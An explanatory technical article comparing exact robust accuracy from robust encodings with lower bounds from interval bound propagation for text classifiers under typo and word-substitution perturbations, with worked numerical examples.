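# Exact and bound-based robust accuracy: enumerating encodings versus interval bound propagation

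## What is robust accuracy, and why is it usually bounded rather than computed?

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Ordinary test accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it correctly labels both the original input and every permitted alteration of it.

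Robust accuracy matters because small changes to the input can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify film review sentences from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, as positive or negative. BERT classified 93.8% of the test sentences correctly, but only 8.7% once a simple search could insert typos. Its true robust accuracy may be even lower, since the search tried only a tiny fraction of the typos available to an attacker. Nobody computed the true figure for that model because there were far too many versions of the sentences to check.

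### Four accuracies and their order

The perturbation set of an input x, written B(x), contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker may submit. It normally includes x itself. Write f for the classifier and y for the correct label, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Each of the four accuracies is then an average over the test examples:

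| Measure | Quantity to average over the examples (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 1[f(x) = y] |
| Robust accuracy | the minimum of 1[f(x̃) = y] over all x̃ in B(x) |
| Attack accuracy | 1[f(a(x)) = y], where a(x) is the member of B(x) that a search returned |
| Certified accuracy | c(x, y), which is 1 if a method has proved f correct on all of B(x), and 0 otherwise |

The names vary from paper to paper. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) calls standard accuracy "nominal", attack accuracy "adversarial", and robust accuracy computed by exhaustive search "oracle".

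Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy, and robust accuracy can never exceed attack accuracy. It is enough to check this on one example. If a sound method has proved the classifier correct on all of B(x), the minimum over B(x) is 1, so a certificate never scores 1 where robustness scores 0. On the other side, a(x) is itself a member of B(x), and the minimum over a set cannot be larger than the value at one of its members. Averaging over examples keeps the order:

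certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

By the same argument, robust accuracy is at most standard accuracy whenever B(x) contains x. These bounds all depend on the proof being sound and the search staying inside B(x).

Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten test reviews in their original form. A search finds alterations that make it mislabel three of them, so attack accuracy is 70%. A proof method shows that no allowed alteration changes the label of four others, so certified accuracy is 40%. The remaining three have neither a counterexample nor a proof, so robust accuracy could be 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on how many of them are robust. A longer search can only lower the upper bound of 70%, and a tighter proof method can only raise the lower bound of 40%.

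Robust accuracy can fall anywhere between its lower and upper bounds. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured the exact value and both bounds for small character-level classifiers, with an attacker who may insert, delete or replace one character anywhere in the sentence. For one group of models on SST-2, interval bound propagation certified 16.06% of sentences, more than 32 points below the exact robust accuracy of 48.78% found by checking every allowed edit. A search attack gave an upper bound of 48.81%, almost equal to the exact value.

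That case is not enough reason to trust attacks. Huang and colleagues let an attacker change up to three characters of an SST sentence into neighbouring keys on the keyboard. One of their classifiers, trained on the output of an attack, scored 74.9% against that same attack but only 25.8% when they tried every allowed version of each sentence. The attack missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flips the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

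### Why nobody lists the whole set

Both teams could compute the exact figure by brute force because they kept their perturbation sets small. For Huang and colleagues, the largest set for an SST sentence held 206 versions with one character change, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three, and they found four changes infeasible. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed more kinds of edit, which gave up to 33,742 versions per SST-2 sentence with one edit, and they ran out of time with two.

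Jones and colleagues let the attacker alter any number of words in a sentence, with at most one typo per word, chosen independently of the others. The attacker may insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, substitute a letter or swap two neighbouring characters, as long as the word's first and last characters stay the same. That condition comes from research on how people read scrambled words. It allows "The movie was miserable" to become "thae mvie wis misreable", but not "th movie as miserable", which drops the end of one word and the start of another.

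The size of the set follows from simple counting. Take a word of L letters, at least three, with no letter doubled.

- There are L − 1 inner gaps and 26 letters to insert, which makes 26(L − 1) insertions. L − 2 of these are duplicates, because putting a second "h" before or after the "h" in "the" gives the same string.
- Each of the L − 2 inner letters allows 25 substitutions and one deletion.
- There are L − 3 swaps of neighbouring inner letters.
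- The unaltered word adds one more.

A word of L letters has 52L − 78 versions in total. That makes 78 versions each for "the" and "was", 182 for "movie" and 390 for "miserable". Since the choices are independent, the sentence has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions, the number Jones and colleagues report. At a thousand classifications per second, checking them all would take about five days.

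Real test sentences are longer. Jones and colleagues give an average of 10^97 versions per sentence for SST-2. The longest sentences dominate this average because the counts vary so widely (43 five-letter words are enough to reach 10^97). But brute force is infeasible even for shorter sentences, since ten five-letter words already have about 4 × 10^22 versions. An older version of the attack, which allows typos in at most two words per sentence, reduces the SST-2 average to 5 million. Even then, the full test set would require about nine billion classifications for each model evaluated.

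Word substitutions, like typos, can produce too many versions of a text to check one by one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, studied an attacker who may replace every word with a similar one, for example "films" with "movies". Each word has only a few candidates, but IMDB film reviews are long, so even the median review has 10^31 versions, and the review with the most has 10^271.

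### The margin, and two ways around the list

A large set is a problem here because of how a neural text classifier works. The network first turns each word or character into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It then passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

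The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The classifier is robust on an example if the smallest margin over B(x) is positive, and robust accuracy is the share of test examples on which it is robust.

If the classifier had two classes and its margin were a sum of separate contributions, one per word, the worst sentence would combine the worst version of each word. We could find it by checking each word separately, which for "the movie was miserable" takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 checks instead of 432 million. This shortcut doesn't generally work for neural networks because their layers mix the words, so the most damaging typo in "movie" can depend on what has happened to "miserable". The problem is hard because of both this mixing and the number of possible sentences. Complete verifiers, algorithms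 that settle every case given enough time, exist, but Huang and colleagues say they need a lot of computation and are difficult to scale.

One of the two remaining practical routes, taken by Jones and colleagues, is to shrink the set of altered sentences and test everything that remains. They put a fixed encoding function in front of the classifier. This function maps the enormous number of altered sentences to a few simplified ones. The classifier receives only the simplified sentences, so a handful of tests can show whether it is correct for every typo in the set.

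Jia et al. and Huang et al. instead build an easily described region that contains the embeddings of every permitted version of the text. They then use interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number through the layers. If the margin stays positive over the whole region, it is positive for every permitted version. But the region also contains points that correspond to no permitted text, and the limits may be looser than necessary, so a classifier can be robust on an example and still not get a certificate. This method therefore gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the shrunken set gives the exact value.

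### What "exact" covers

Exact robust accuracy applies only to the test examples and perturbation set used to compute it. If the set leaves out "th movie as miserable", the result doesn't cover that sentence, even if people are likely to type it.

When an input has more than 10,000 possible encodings, Jones and colleagues skip the enumeration and count the example as broken. This applies to 0.009% of their test examples, pooled over six tasks. The shortcut can only lower the reported accuracy, so strictly speaking the result is a very tight lower bound.

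Sampling error is a bigger matter. The test sentences are a finite sample, and what people usually want to know is how the classifier would do on sentences of that kind in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger unseen population. Robustness on each example is a yes-or-no result, so the usual formula for a proportion applies. With accuracy p on n examples, the standard error is

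√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Jones and colleagues took their tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), and their best system has a robust accuracy of 80.7% on SST-2. *GLUE* lists about 1,800 test sentences for this task, and Hugging Face's dataset page, *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, gives the exact number as 1,821. The standard error is therefore √(0.807 × 0.193 / 1,821), or about 0.92 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 78.9% to 82.5%. This assumes that the sentences are independent draws. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

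An uncertainty of this size matters little when two systems differ by 30 points, but a great deal when their scores are close. A second version of the system of Jones and colleagues scores 80.1% on SST-2, 0.6 points lower than the first, or about eleven sentences. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. Both versions were tested on the same sentences, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison would probably have a smaller standard error, but the two percentages alone don't establish which version is more robust. The problem is common in language research. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that for several GLUE tasks the test sets are too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing models.

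With ten reviews, sampling error is the largest source of uncertainty. Suppose someone settles the three open cases in the earlier example and the exact robust accuracy is 60%. The standard error is 15 points, but the simple formula behind that figure is unreliable for samples this small. If all ten reviews had been robust, it would have given a standard error of zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples. For six robust reviews out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%, which is wider than the 40% to 70% bracket left by the search and the proof.

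## How does collapsing the perturbation set give the exact figure?

Jones and colleagues named their method robust encodings, or RobEn. If α is the encoding function and g is the classifier behind it, the whole system predicts, for any sentence x,

f(x) = g(α(x))

They build α first. To train g, they encode the training sentences and train in the ordinary way, with no attacks and no bounds.

### Why it is enough to test the encodings

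A reachable encoding is one that α produces from at least one member of the perturbation set. The set of all of them is

B_α(x) = {α(x̃) : x̃ in B(x)}

For an example with correct label y, the proof that we can check robustness on the encodings takes two lines:

min of 1[g(α(x̃)) = y] over all x̃ in B(x)

= min of 1[g(z) = y] over all z in B_α(x)

The two minima are equal because the prediction depends on x̃ only through α(x̃), so the same values appear in both, with fewer repetitions in the second.

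If g labels every reachable encoding correctly, no altered sentence can fool the system. If g gets one wrong, some sentence in B(x) produces that encoding, and an attacker could submit it as a real counterexample. Interval bound propagation doesn't guarantee such a counterexample, since we can't tell from a failed bound whether the classifier makes an error or the bound is too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify, and nobody can observe how many there are. Testing all of B_α(x) produces no false negatives.

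The proof assumes nothing about g except that it always returns the same label for the same input, so g could be a two-layer network, BERT or something far larger. We only run g on a few complete sentences, so we never need to track a range of values through its layers.

The equality also holds when α leaves every sentence unchanged, but then B_α(x) is B(x) and we still have 10^97 sentences to test. The method is practical only if B_α(x) is small and we can list it without going through B(x).

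### Encoding each word separately

Jones and colleagues solve the listing problem by encoding every word on its own, without looking at its neighbours. For a sentence with words x_1, ..., x_L,

α(x) = [π(x_1), π(x_2), ..., π(x_L)]

where π is a fixed function that turns one string of characters into one encoded word. The encodings that a single word w can reach are

B_π(w) = {π(w̃) : w̃ in B(w)}

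where B(w) contains w and all its permitted typos. The attacker also chooses the typos independently, so the reachable encodings of the sentence are all the ways of picking one member of B_π(x_1), one member of B_π(x_2), and so on. Their number is the product of the per-word numbers:

|B_α(x)| = |B_π(x_1)| × |B_π(x_2)| × ... × |B_π(x_L)|

If the attacker may not combine the typos freely, the product is an upper limit instead.

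The versions of "the movie was miserable" are again all combinations of the same 728 single-word versions. We apply π to each of the 728, which is a table lookup and doesn't involve the classifier. Suppose the versions of "movie" map to two encodings in total, and the versions of each other word map to only one. The sentence then has 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 reachable encodings, and we can determine whether the system is robust on it by running g twice.

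It no longer matters that g mixes the words, because we test every combination it could receive. We can also store each word's list and reuse it, since B_π(w) doesn't depend on the sentence or the task.

A learned typo corrector also replaces misspelt words before classification, but it doesn't offer the same shortcut. Jones and colleagues tested one as a rival defence and could only test it with attacks. They point out that correctors sometimes choose the wrong word, so an exact figure would require a search over all the altered sentences. A corrector that uses context makes this worse, because it may repair the same typo differently depending on the typos around it, and we could then learn little about the sentence from separate lists for each word.

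### Which words share an encoding

We still need to choose π so that a word and its typos have few encodings in total. The encoded words could in principle be arbitrary symbols, since g learns during training how to use them, so the important choice is which strings share a symbol.

Jones and colleagues use a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the most frequent in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (a large collection of texts) that also appear in GloVe (a published list of word embeddings). They sort these words into clusters and give all the words in a cluster the same encoding.

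They illustrate the problem with five words, "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt", which have several typos in common:

| Words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | auet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | aboupt |

A function whose only input is the string "aut" must give it the same encoding whether the writer meant "at" or "aunt". If "at" and "aunt" have different encodings, at least one of them has a different encoding from "aut". That word can then reach two encodings, its own and that of "aut".

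Every vocabulary word has a single reachable encoding only if any two words that share a typo are in the same cluster. To find these clusters, Jones and colleagues build a graph that links any two vocabulary words that share a typo. Each connected component of the graph, a group of words linked directly or through other words, becomes one cluster.

All five words in the example end up in the same group. "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so they are merged. A word that hardly anyone uses therefore prevents the classifier from distinguishing two of the most useful words in the group. The agglomerative clusters that Jones and colleagues propose as an alternative avoid some of these merges, but a few words will then reach more than one encoding.

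If a string outside the vocabulary could be a typo of one or more vocabulary words, it gets the encoding of the most frequent of them. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", so it gets the encoding of "at". This keeps the number of possible encodings low for the common word, while the rare word gets the extra one. A typo that is itself a vocabulary word, such as "ant" for "aunt", keeps its own encoding. Any other string gets a special out-of-vocabulary encoding.

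For use with BERT, they represent each cluster by its most frequent member and the out-of-vocabulary encoding by BERT's mask marker, a placeholder for a hidden word. The encoded sentence then consists mostly of ordinary English words, so BERT can use what it learned in pretraining. Words in unaltered sentences are replaced too. If "abet" is in the cluster represented by "about", the classifier receives "about" even when someone correctly writes "abet".

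### Scoring a set of clusters

To decide which merges are worthwhile, Jones and colleagues score stability and fidelity separately and then combine the scores. Let C be a clustering of the vocabulary words w_1, ..., w_N, and let ρ(w) be the frequency of w as a share of all the vocabulary words in the text. The stability score is

Stab(C) = −Σ_i ρ(w_i) |B_π(w_i)|

Without the minus sign, this is the average number of encodings a word can reach, with common words counting for more. The best possible score is −1, when every word can reach only one encoding.

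Fidelity is harder to define because what an encoding has to preserve depends on the task. Jones and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can use the same encoding for 2 and 6 when telling odd numbers from even ones, but needs different encodings to find the remainder after division by 3. Since they want one encoding function for many tasks, they cautiously assume that giving different words the same encoding always loses some fidelity.

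How much it loses depends on frequency. If "at" and "abet" share an encoding, most of its occurrences in the training data come from "at", so the classifier learns to treat it as "at". Sentences with "at" hardly suffer, while sentences with "abet" do. To express this, they give each word w_i a vector v_i with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each cluster C_j gets the frequency-weighted average of its words' vectors:

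μ_j = Σ ρ(w_i) v_i / Σ ρ(w_i), with both sums over the words in C_j

The fidelity score measures how far the words lie from the averages of their clusters. With c(i) for the cluster of word w_i,

Fid(C) = −Σ_i ρ(w_i) ‖v_i − μ_c(i)‖²

This is 0 when every word has its own cluster and negative otherwise. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss is 2ab/(a + b). If b is much smaller than a, the loss is about 2b, so merging a rare word with a common one loses very little. If the two words are equally common, the loss is a, half their combined frequency.

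The combined score is

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Higher is better for all three scores. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix minimises Φ, which doesn't fit these definitions. The main text describes merges that increase it.) As γ approaches 0, stability dominates and the result is the connected components. As γ approaches 1, every word gets its own cluster. Jones and colleagues use γ = 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development set, a separate set of sentences for tuning.

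There are too many ways to cluster 100,000 words to try them all, so a greedy procedure builds the clusters. It starts with each word in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the pair whose merger raises Φ the most, and stops when no merger would raise Φ.

We can work through the procedure by hand if we treat the five words as the whole vocabulary and invent frequencies for them: 60% for "at", 30% for "about", 6% for "aunt", 3% for "abrupt" and 1% for "abet". With every word separate, "at" and "about" reach one encoding each, because every typo they share with a rarer word maps to them. "Aunt" and "abrupt" reach two each, and "abet" reaches four. That gives Stab = −1.12, Fid = 0 and Φ = −0.784.

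The best first merge is "at" with "aunt", which raises Φ to −0.768. The procedure then merges "about" with "abrupt", raising Φ to −0.763, and adds "abet" to that cluster, raising Φ to −0.761. It stops there because merging the two remaining clusters would lower Φ sharply.

| Clustering | Stab | Fid | Φ at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | −1.12 | 0 | −0.784 |
| {at, aunt} and {about, abrupt, abet} | −1.01 | −0.181 | −0.761 |
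| All five together | −1.00 | −0.545 | −0.864 |

Splitting the connected component in two lowers stability by only 0.01 here, since "abet" is the only word that can still map to two encodings, but it lets the classifier distinguish "at" from "about".

On the full vocabulary, the procedure considers merging two clusters only if a word in one shares a typo with a word in the other, so an agglomerative cluster always lies inside a single connected component. Jones and colleagues' published code uses this fact by finding the connected components first and then splitting the agglomerative step into two jobs that can run in parallel. Jones and colleagues build each set of clusters once and use it unchanged for all six tasks.

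### How many encodings are left

The resulting sets are very small. With agglomerative clusters, most examples in both SST-2 and RTE have fewer than nine reachable encodings, and one is the most common number. When there is only one, no typo in the perturbation set changes what the classifier receives, so a single run settles the example. Jones and colleagues report how often this happens on each task:

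| Task | Connected components | Agglomerative clusters |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 86.9% | 65.6% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| MRPC (do two news sentences mean the same?) | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| MNLI (does one text follow from another, ten kinds of source) | 45.3% | 35.4% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another, earlier competitions) | 40.4% | 25.2% |
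| Average | 61.9% | 45.9% |

Input length probably explains much of the difference between tasks, since a single word with two reachable encodings excludes an example from the count. If each word independently had a 98% chance of having only one reachable encoding, 67% of 20-word inputs would have only one, compared with 13% of 100-word inputs. SST-2 is the only one of the six tasks whose input is a single text rather than a pair.

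Agglomerative clusters have lower shares because they leave some words with several encodings by design. Connected components guarantee a single encoding for every vocabulary word. They still fall short of 100% because real sentences also contain strings outside the vocabulary, such as rare names, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The five-word vocabulary shows how this happens. The name "abbott", in lower case, is not in it and is more than one typo away from all five words, so it gets the out-of-vocabulary encoding. But an attacker can change one letter to make "abbout", which is also a typo of "about" and gets the encoding of "about". So "abbott" can reach two encodings even though we used the most stable clusters available. (The actual vocabulary is much larger, but some names and rare words will always be missing from it.)

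Jones and colleagues also studied an attacker who can reorder the inner letters of each word but can't add, remove or replace any, which avoids this problem. Each cluster is then identified by a word's first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter. For example, "movie" and "mvoie" both give m, iov, e. Reordering the inner letters can't change the cluster, whether or not the word is in the vocabulary, so every sentence has exactly one reachable encoding and robust accuracy equals standard accuracy.

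The two attackers differ in whether repeated changes can produce strings that a single change can't. Reordering a word's letters twice gives a result that one reordering could have given, so the perturbation sets of two words are either identical or disjoint, and they already define the clusters. Single-letter typos can accumulate. For example, two typos can turn "about" into "abbott", and "at" is linked to "about" through "abet".

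### When the list is too long

The number of reachable encodings is a product, so it can still grow exponentially. In the example with two clusters, "abet" has two reachable encodings and the other four words have one each. A text that uses "abet" thirteen times has 2^13 = 8,192 reachable encodings, and one that uses it fourteen times has 16,384.

The limit of 10,000 encodings, above which Jones and colleagues count an example as broken, falls between these two numbers. They would test every encoding of the first text, but would count the second as broken even if the classifier were right on all 16,384 of its encodings. Across all six tasks, this lowers accuracy by at most 0.009 percentage points. The effect on a single task depends on how many of the untested examples it contains, but one such sentence among the 1,821 in SST-2 would lower that task's result by only 0.05 points.

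The limit is there to save time and could be higher. At a thousand classifications per second, the text with fourteen uses of "abet" would take about 16 seconds. The search can also stop at the first error, so only robust examples need the full list.

The stability score helps bound these products. The product of n positive numbers is at most their average raised to the nth power. If the words of a 20-word sentence can reach 1.1 encodings on average, the sentence has at most six reachable encodings, since 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7. But Stab is an average over a whole collection of text, so a particular sentence, such as one full of "abet", can have far more reachable encodings than Stab suggests.

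### An attacker who may change only a few words

So far the attacker could put a typo in every word. An attacker who wants to avoid notice might alter only a few, so suppose the attacker may change at most b words. Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy when b = 0, and equals robust accuracy against the unrestricted attacker when b is the number of words.

Enumeration gives an exact result for every value in between. Changing the encoding at one position requires altering the word there, which uses one of the attacker's b changes. The reachable encodings are therefore the members of B_α(x) that differ from α(x) in at most b positions. We list these and run g on each. In the text with fourteen uses of "abet", an attacker limited to four words can switch the encoding of zero to four of them. That makes 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001 = 1,471 reachable encodings, which brings the text from above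 the limit of 10,000 to well below it.

Jones and colleagues computed robust accuracy this way for BERT with agglomerative clusters. On all six tasks, an attacker who could alter up to four words lowered accuracy exactly as much as one who could alter every word, so whenever typos could cause an error, altering at most four words was enough.

The small number of encodings largely explains this. If a sentence has fewer than nine reachable encodings, at most three of its words can have more than one, because four such words would give at least 2^4 = 16. Three typos are then enough to reach every encoding, and any further typos leave the classifier's input unchanged. This covers most examples in SST-2 and RTE. In sentences with more than four words that have multiple encodings, a fifth typo could make a difference, but in the measurements it never did.

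The finding is specific to this system. Without an encoding step, almost any typo can change the input that BERT receives, so typos well beyond the fourth could do further damage.

Jones and colleagues present the exact treatment of limited attackers as an advantage over earlier certificates, which they say can't give a tighter guarantee when the attacker can make only a few changes. That claim is too broad, because Huang and colleagues had already used a region called a simplex for such attackers.

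## How does interval bound propagation produce a lower bound?

Enumeration requires a short list of inputs, which usually doesn't exist without an encoding step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the list with a box that contains the vectors of every permitted version of the text. Each coordinate in the box can vary within its own interval, independently of the others.

IBP applies interval arithmetic, a general method for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, to neural networks. It is usually credited to two papers. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks using several kinds of region to bound the neurons. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain boxes were enough to beat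 the best verified results of the time on several image benchmarks. Their attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, so the perturbation set was already a box, but text needs an extra step to produce one.

### The rules for each layer

Suppose each input x_j of a layer lies between a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j. For weighted sums, it is easier to describe the intervals by their centres and radii:

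μ = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u − l) / 2

An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds constants, Wx + b. Its outputs have the centres and radii

μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Moving x_j by up to r_j from its centre changes the sum for neuron i by up to |W_ij| r_j, whatever the sign of the weight. In a box, all the inputs can take their worst values at once, so these changes add up.

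For example, a neuron might compute 2x_1 − 3x_2 + 1, with x_1 between 0 and 2 and x_2 between 1 and 3. The input centres are 1 and 2, and both radii are 1. The output has centre 2 − 6 + 1 = −3 and radius 2 + 3 = 5, so it lies between −8 and 2. Both limits are exact for this box, since x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 3 give −8, and x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1 give 2.

The layer then usually applies an activation function to each sum. Common choices, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), sigmoid and tanh, never decrease when their input increases, so applying the function to the interval's two limits gives the limits of the output. ReLU turns the interval from −8 to 2 into one from 0 to 2.

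These rules cover simple networks, but many language models also multiply neurons by each other, for example to score pairs of words in an attention layer. The affine rule doesn't apply to these products because it assumes fixed weights, and here both factors vary. Jia and colleagues use the fact that the smallest and largest values of a product occur when each factor is at one of its limits. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products of their limits are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. For a sum of products, they add the lower limits together and the upper limits together.

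They also give a rule for softmax, which turns a list of scores z into positive shares that sum to 1. The share of item c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all items. It is highest when c has its highest score and every other item has its lowest:

highest share of c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)), with the sum over all j other than c

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the lowest share. If two items both have scores between 0 and 1, each share lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

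The last layer produces an interval for the score of each class. The simplest final test subtracts the highest upper limit of any other class from the lower limit for the correct class, and certifies the example if the result is positive. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still defines the worst margin this way. We can often get a tighter limit by bounding the difference between two scores directly.

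### Why the limit is safe

Take any permitted version of the text. Its vectors lie in the starting box. If the values it produces in one layer lie in that layer's box, its values in the next layer must lie in the next box, since each rule covers everything that the previous box can produce. The same holds at every layer up to the margin. This gives

IBP's lower limit ≤ lowest margin over the starting box ≤ lowest margin over B(x)

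If the lower limit is positive, the classifier is therefore right on every member of B(x), so the fraction of examples with a positive lower limit is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The argument is simple enough for a computer to check. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for writing neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a checker that recomputes each neuron's interval from the intervals before it. According to *TorchLean*, a certificate whose intervals are wider than the recomputed ones is still sound, but one with narrower intervals needs further proof.

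IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many texts the box covers. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in five seconds with one of their networks, while their search for attacks on the same reviews took over three hours. Melis and colleagues point out that finding the true lowest margin is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

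### From words to a region

Jia and colleagues build the starting box one word at a time. At each position, they record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all allowed words, including the original. Suppose "films" has the vector (0.2, 0.9) and its only substitute, "movies", has (0.5, 0.4). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. Each further word in the text multiplies the number of possible texts but adds only one such box, so IBP can handle a review with 10^31 versions.

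The box also contains points that correspond to neither word, such as (0.2, 0.4). A neuron that adds the two coordinates outputs 1.1 for "films" and 0.9 for "movies", but its output ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 over the whole box.

Jia and colleagues avoid some of this excess by first passing each word's vector through a small learned layer, then drawing the box around the results. The layer handles one word at a time, so running it on every allowed word takes little compute. In training, the layer can learn to arrange similar words so that a box fits them closely. With the box drawn after the layer, their convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews. When they left the layer out, or drew the box before it, they couldn't train the network to more than 52.2%.

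A box suits an attacker who may replace every word. Huang and colleagues studied attackers who may change at most δ words or characters, for example three, and a box would also contain texts in which everything has changed. They use a region called a simplex instead. Let x_0 be the vector of the original text (all its word or character vectors joined together), and let p_1, ..., p_M be the vectors of the texts with exactly one substitution. The corners of the region are

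x_0 and x_0 + δ(p_m − x_0), for m = 1, ..., M

and the region consists of all weighted averages of these corners. Every text with k substitutions at different positions, where k is at most δ, lies inside it. Substitutions at different positions change different coordinates, so their effects add up, and we can write the text's vector as

x_0 + Σ (p_m − x_0) = (1 − k/δ) x_0 + (1/δ) Σ [x_0 + δ(p_m − x_0)]

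with both sums over the k substitutions. The right-hand side is a weighted average of corners, because the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

A larger budget moves the corners outwards but doesn't add any, so character changes to an SST sentence never produce more than about 200 corners. Huang and colleagues run every corner through the first layer and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. This is enough because a weighted sum always reaches its extremes at corners, and this remains true after a non-decreasing activation function is applied. They use the ordinary box rules from the second layer onwards.

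The simplex is tighter than a box, as Huang and colleagues describe it, only for some sentences. Suppose an attacker may make three substitutions, and one available substitution lowers a neuron by 4 while four others, at different positions, lower it by 1 each. The attacker can lower the neuron by at most 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The simplex allows a drop of 3 × 4 = 12, because it multiplies the largest drop from a single substitution by δ = 3, while a box could allow as little as 4 + 4 = 8. In a longer sentence with forty of the weaker substitutions, the simplex still allows 12, but a box allows at least 44. Both limits are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the tighter one for each neuron.

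### A robust classifier that IBP can't certify

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how IBP can fail:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + 3)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2 + 3)

margin = h_1 + h_2 − 3

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so their centres are 0 and their radii are 1. The weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The absolute values in each row add up to 2, so both weighted sums have radius 2. Their centres are 3, so they lie between 1 and 5. ReLU leaves these limits unchanged because they are positive. The margin has centre 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 and radius 2 + 2 = 4, which gives an interval from −1 to 7. Since the lower limit is negative, IBP can't certify the example.

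We can find the true margin by hand. Both weighted sums are always positive, so ReLU never changes anything and

margin = (x_1 + x_2 + 3) + (x_1 − x_2 + 3) − 3 = 2x_1 + 3

This lies between 1 and 5, so the classifier is right everywhere in the box.

Now suppose the input is a text of two words, each with two permitted versions, which the network represents by the numbers −1 and 1. The perturbation set then has only four members, the corners of the square, and we can test them all:

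| x_1 | x_2 | h_1 | h_2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Every margin is positive, so four runs of the network prove that it is robust on this example. If the attacker could choose any point in the square, testing the corners wouldn't be enough for a general network, because its margin could be lower between them.

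### Where the looseness comes from

IBP's limit of −1 combines h_1 = 1 with h_2 = 1. Each value is possible, but no input produces both, because h_1 is 1 only when x_2 is −1 and h_2 is 1 only when x_2 is 1. In the true margin, x_2 cancels out because it raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other. IBP misses this cancellation when it adds the two neurons because it keeps only a separate interval for each. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for why interval bounds generally aren't the tightest possible.

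*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives another small example on the same square. The lowest margin there is 0.3, but IBP's lower bound is −0.6. In this example, even the smallest box around the hidden neurons' values contains combinations that no input can produce. These errors can accumulate in deeper networks.

IBP can also lose the relationship between a neuron's values before and after ReLU. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates this for a neuron whose input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1, and the two intervals alone allow z = −1 together with ReLU(z) = 1. For a network that computes ReLU(z) − z, IBP would then give an interval from −1 to 2, although the true range is 0 to 1.

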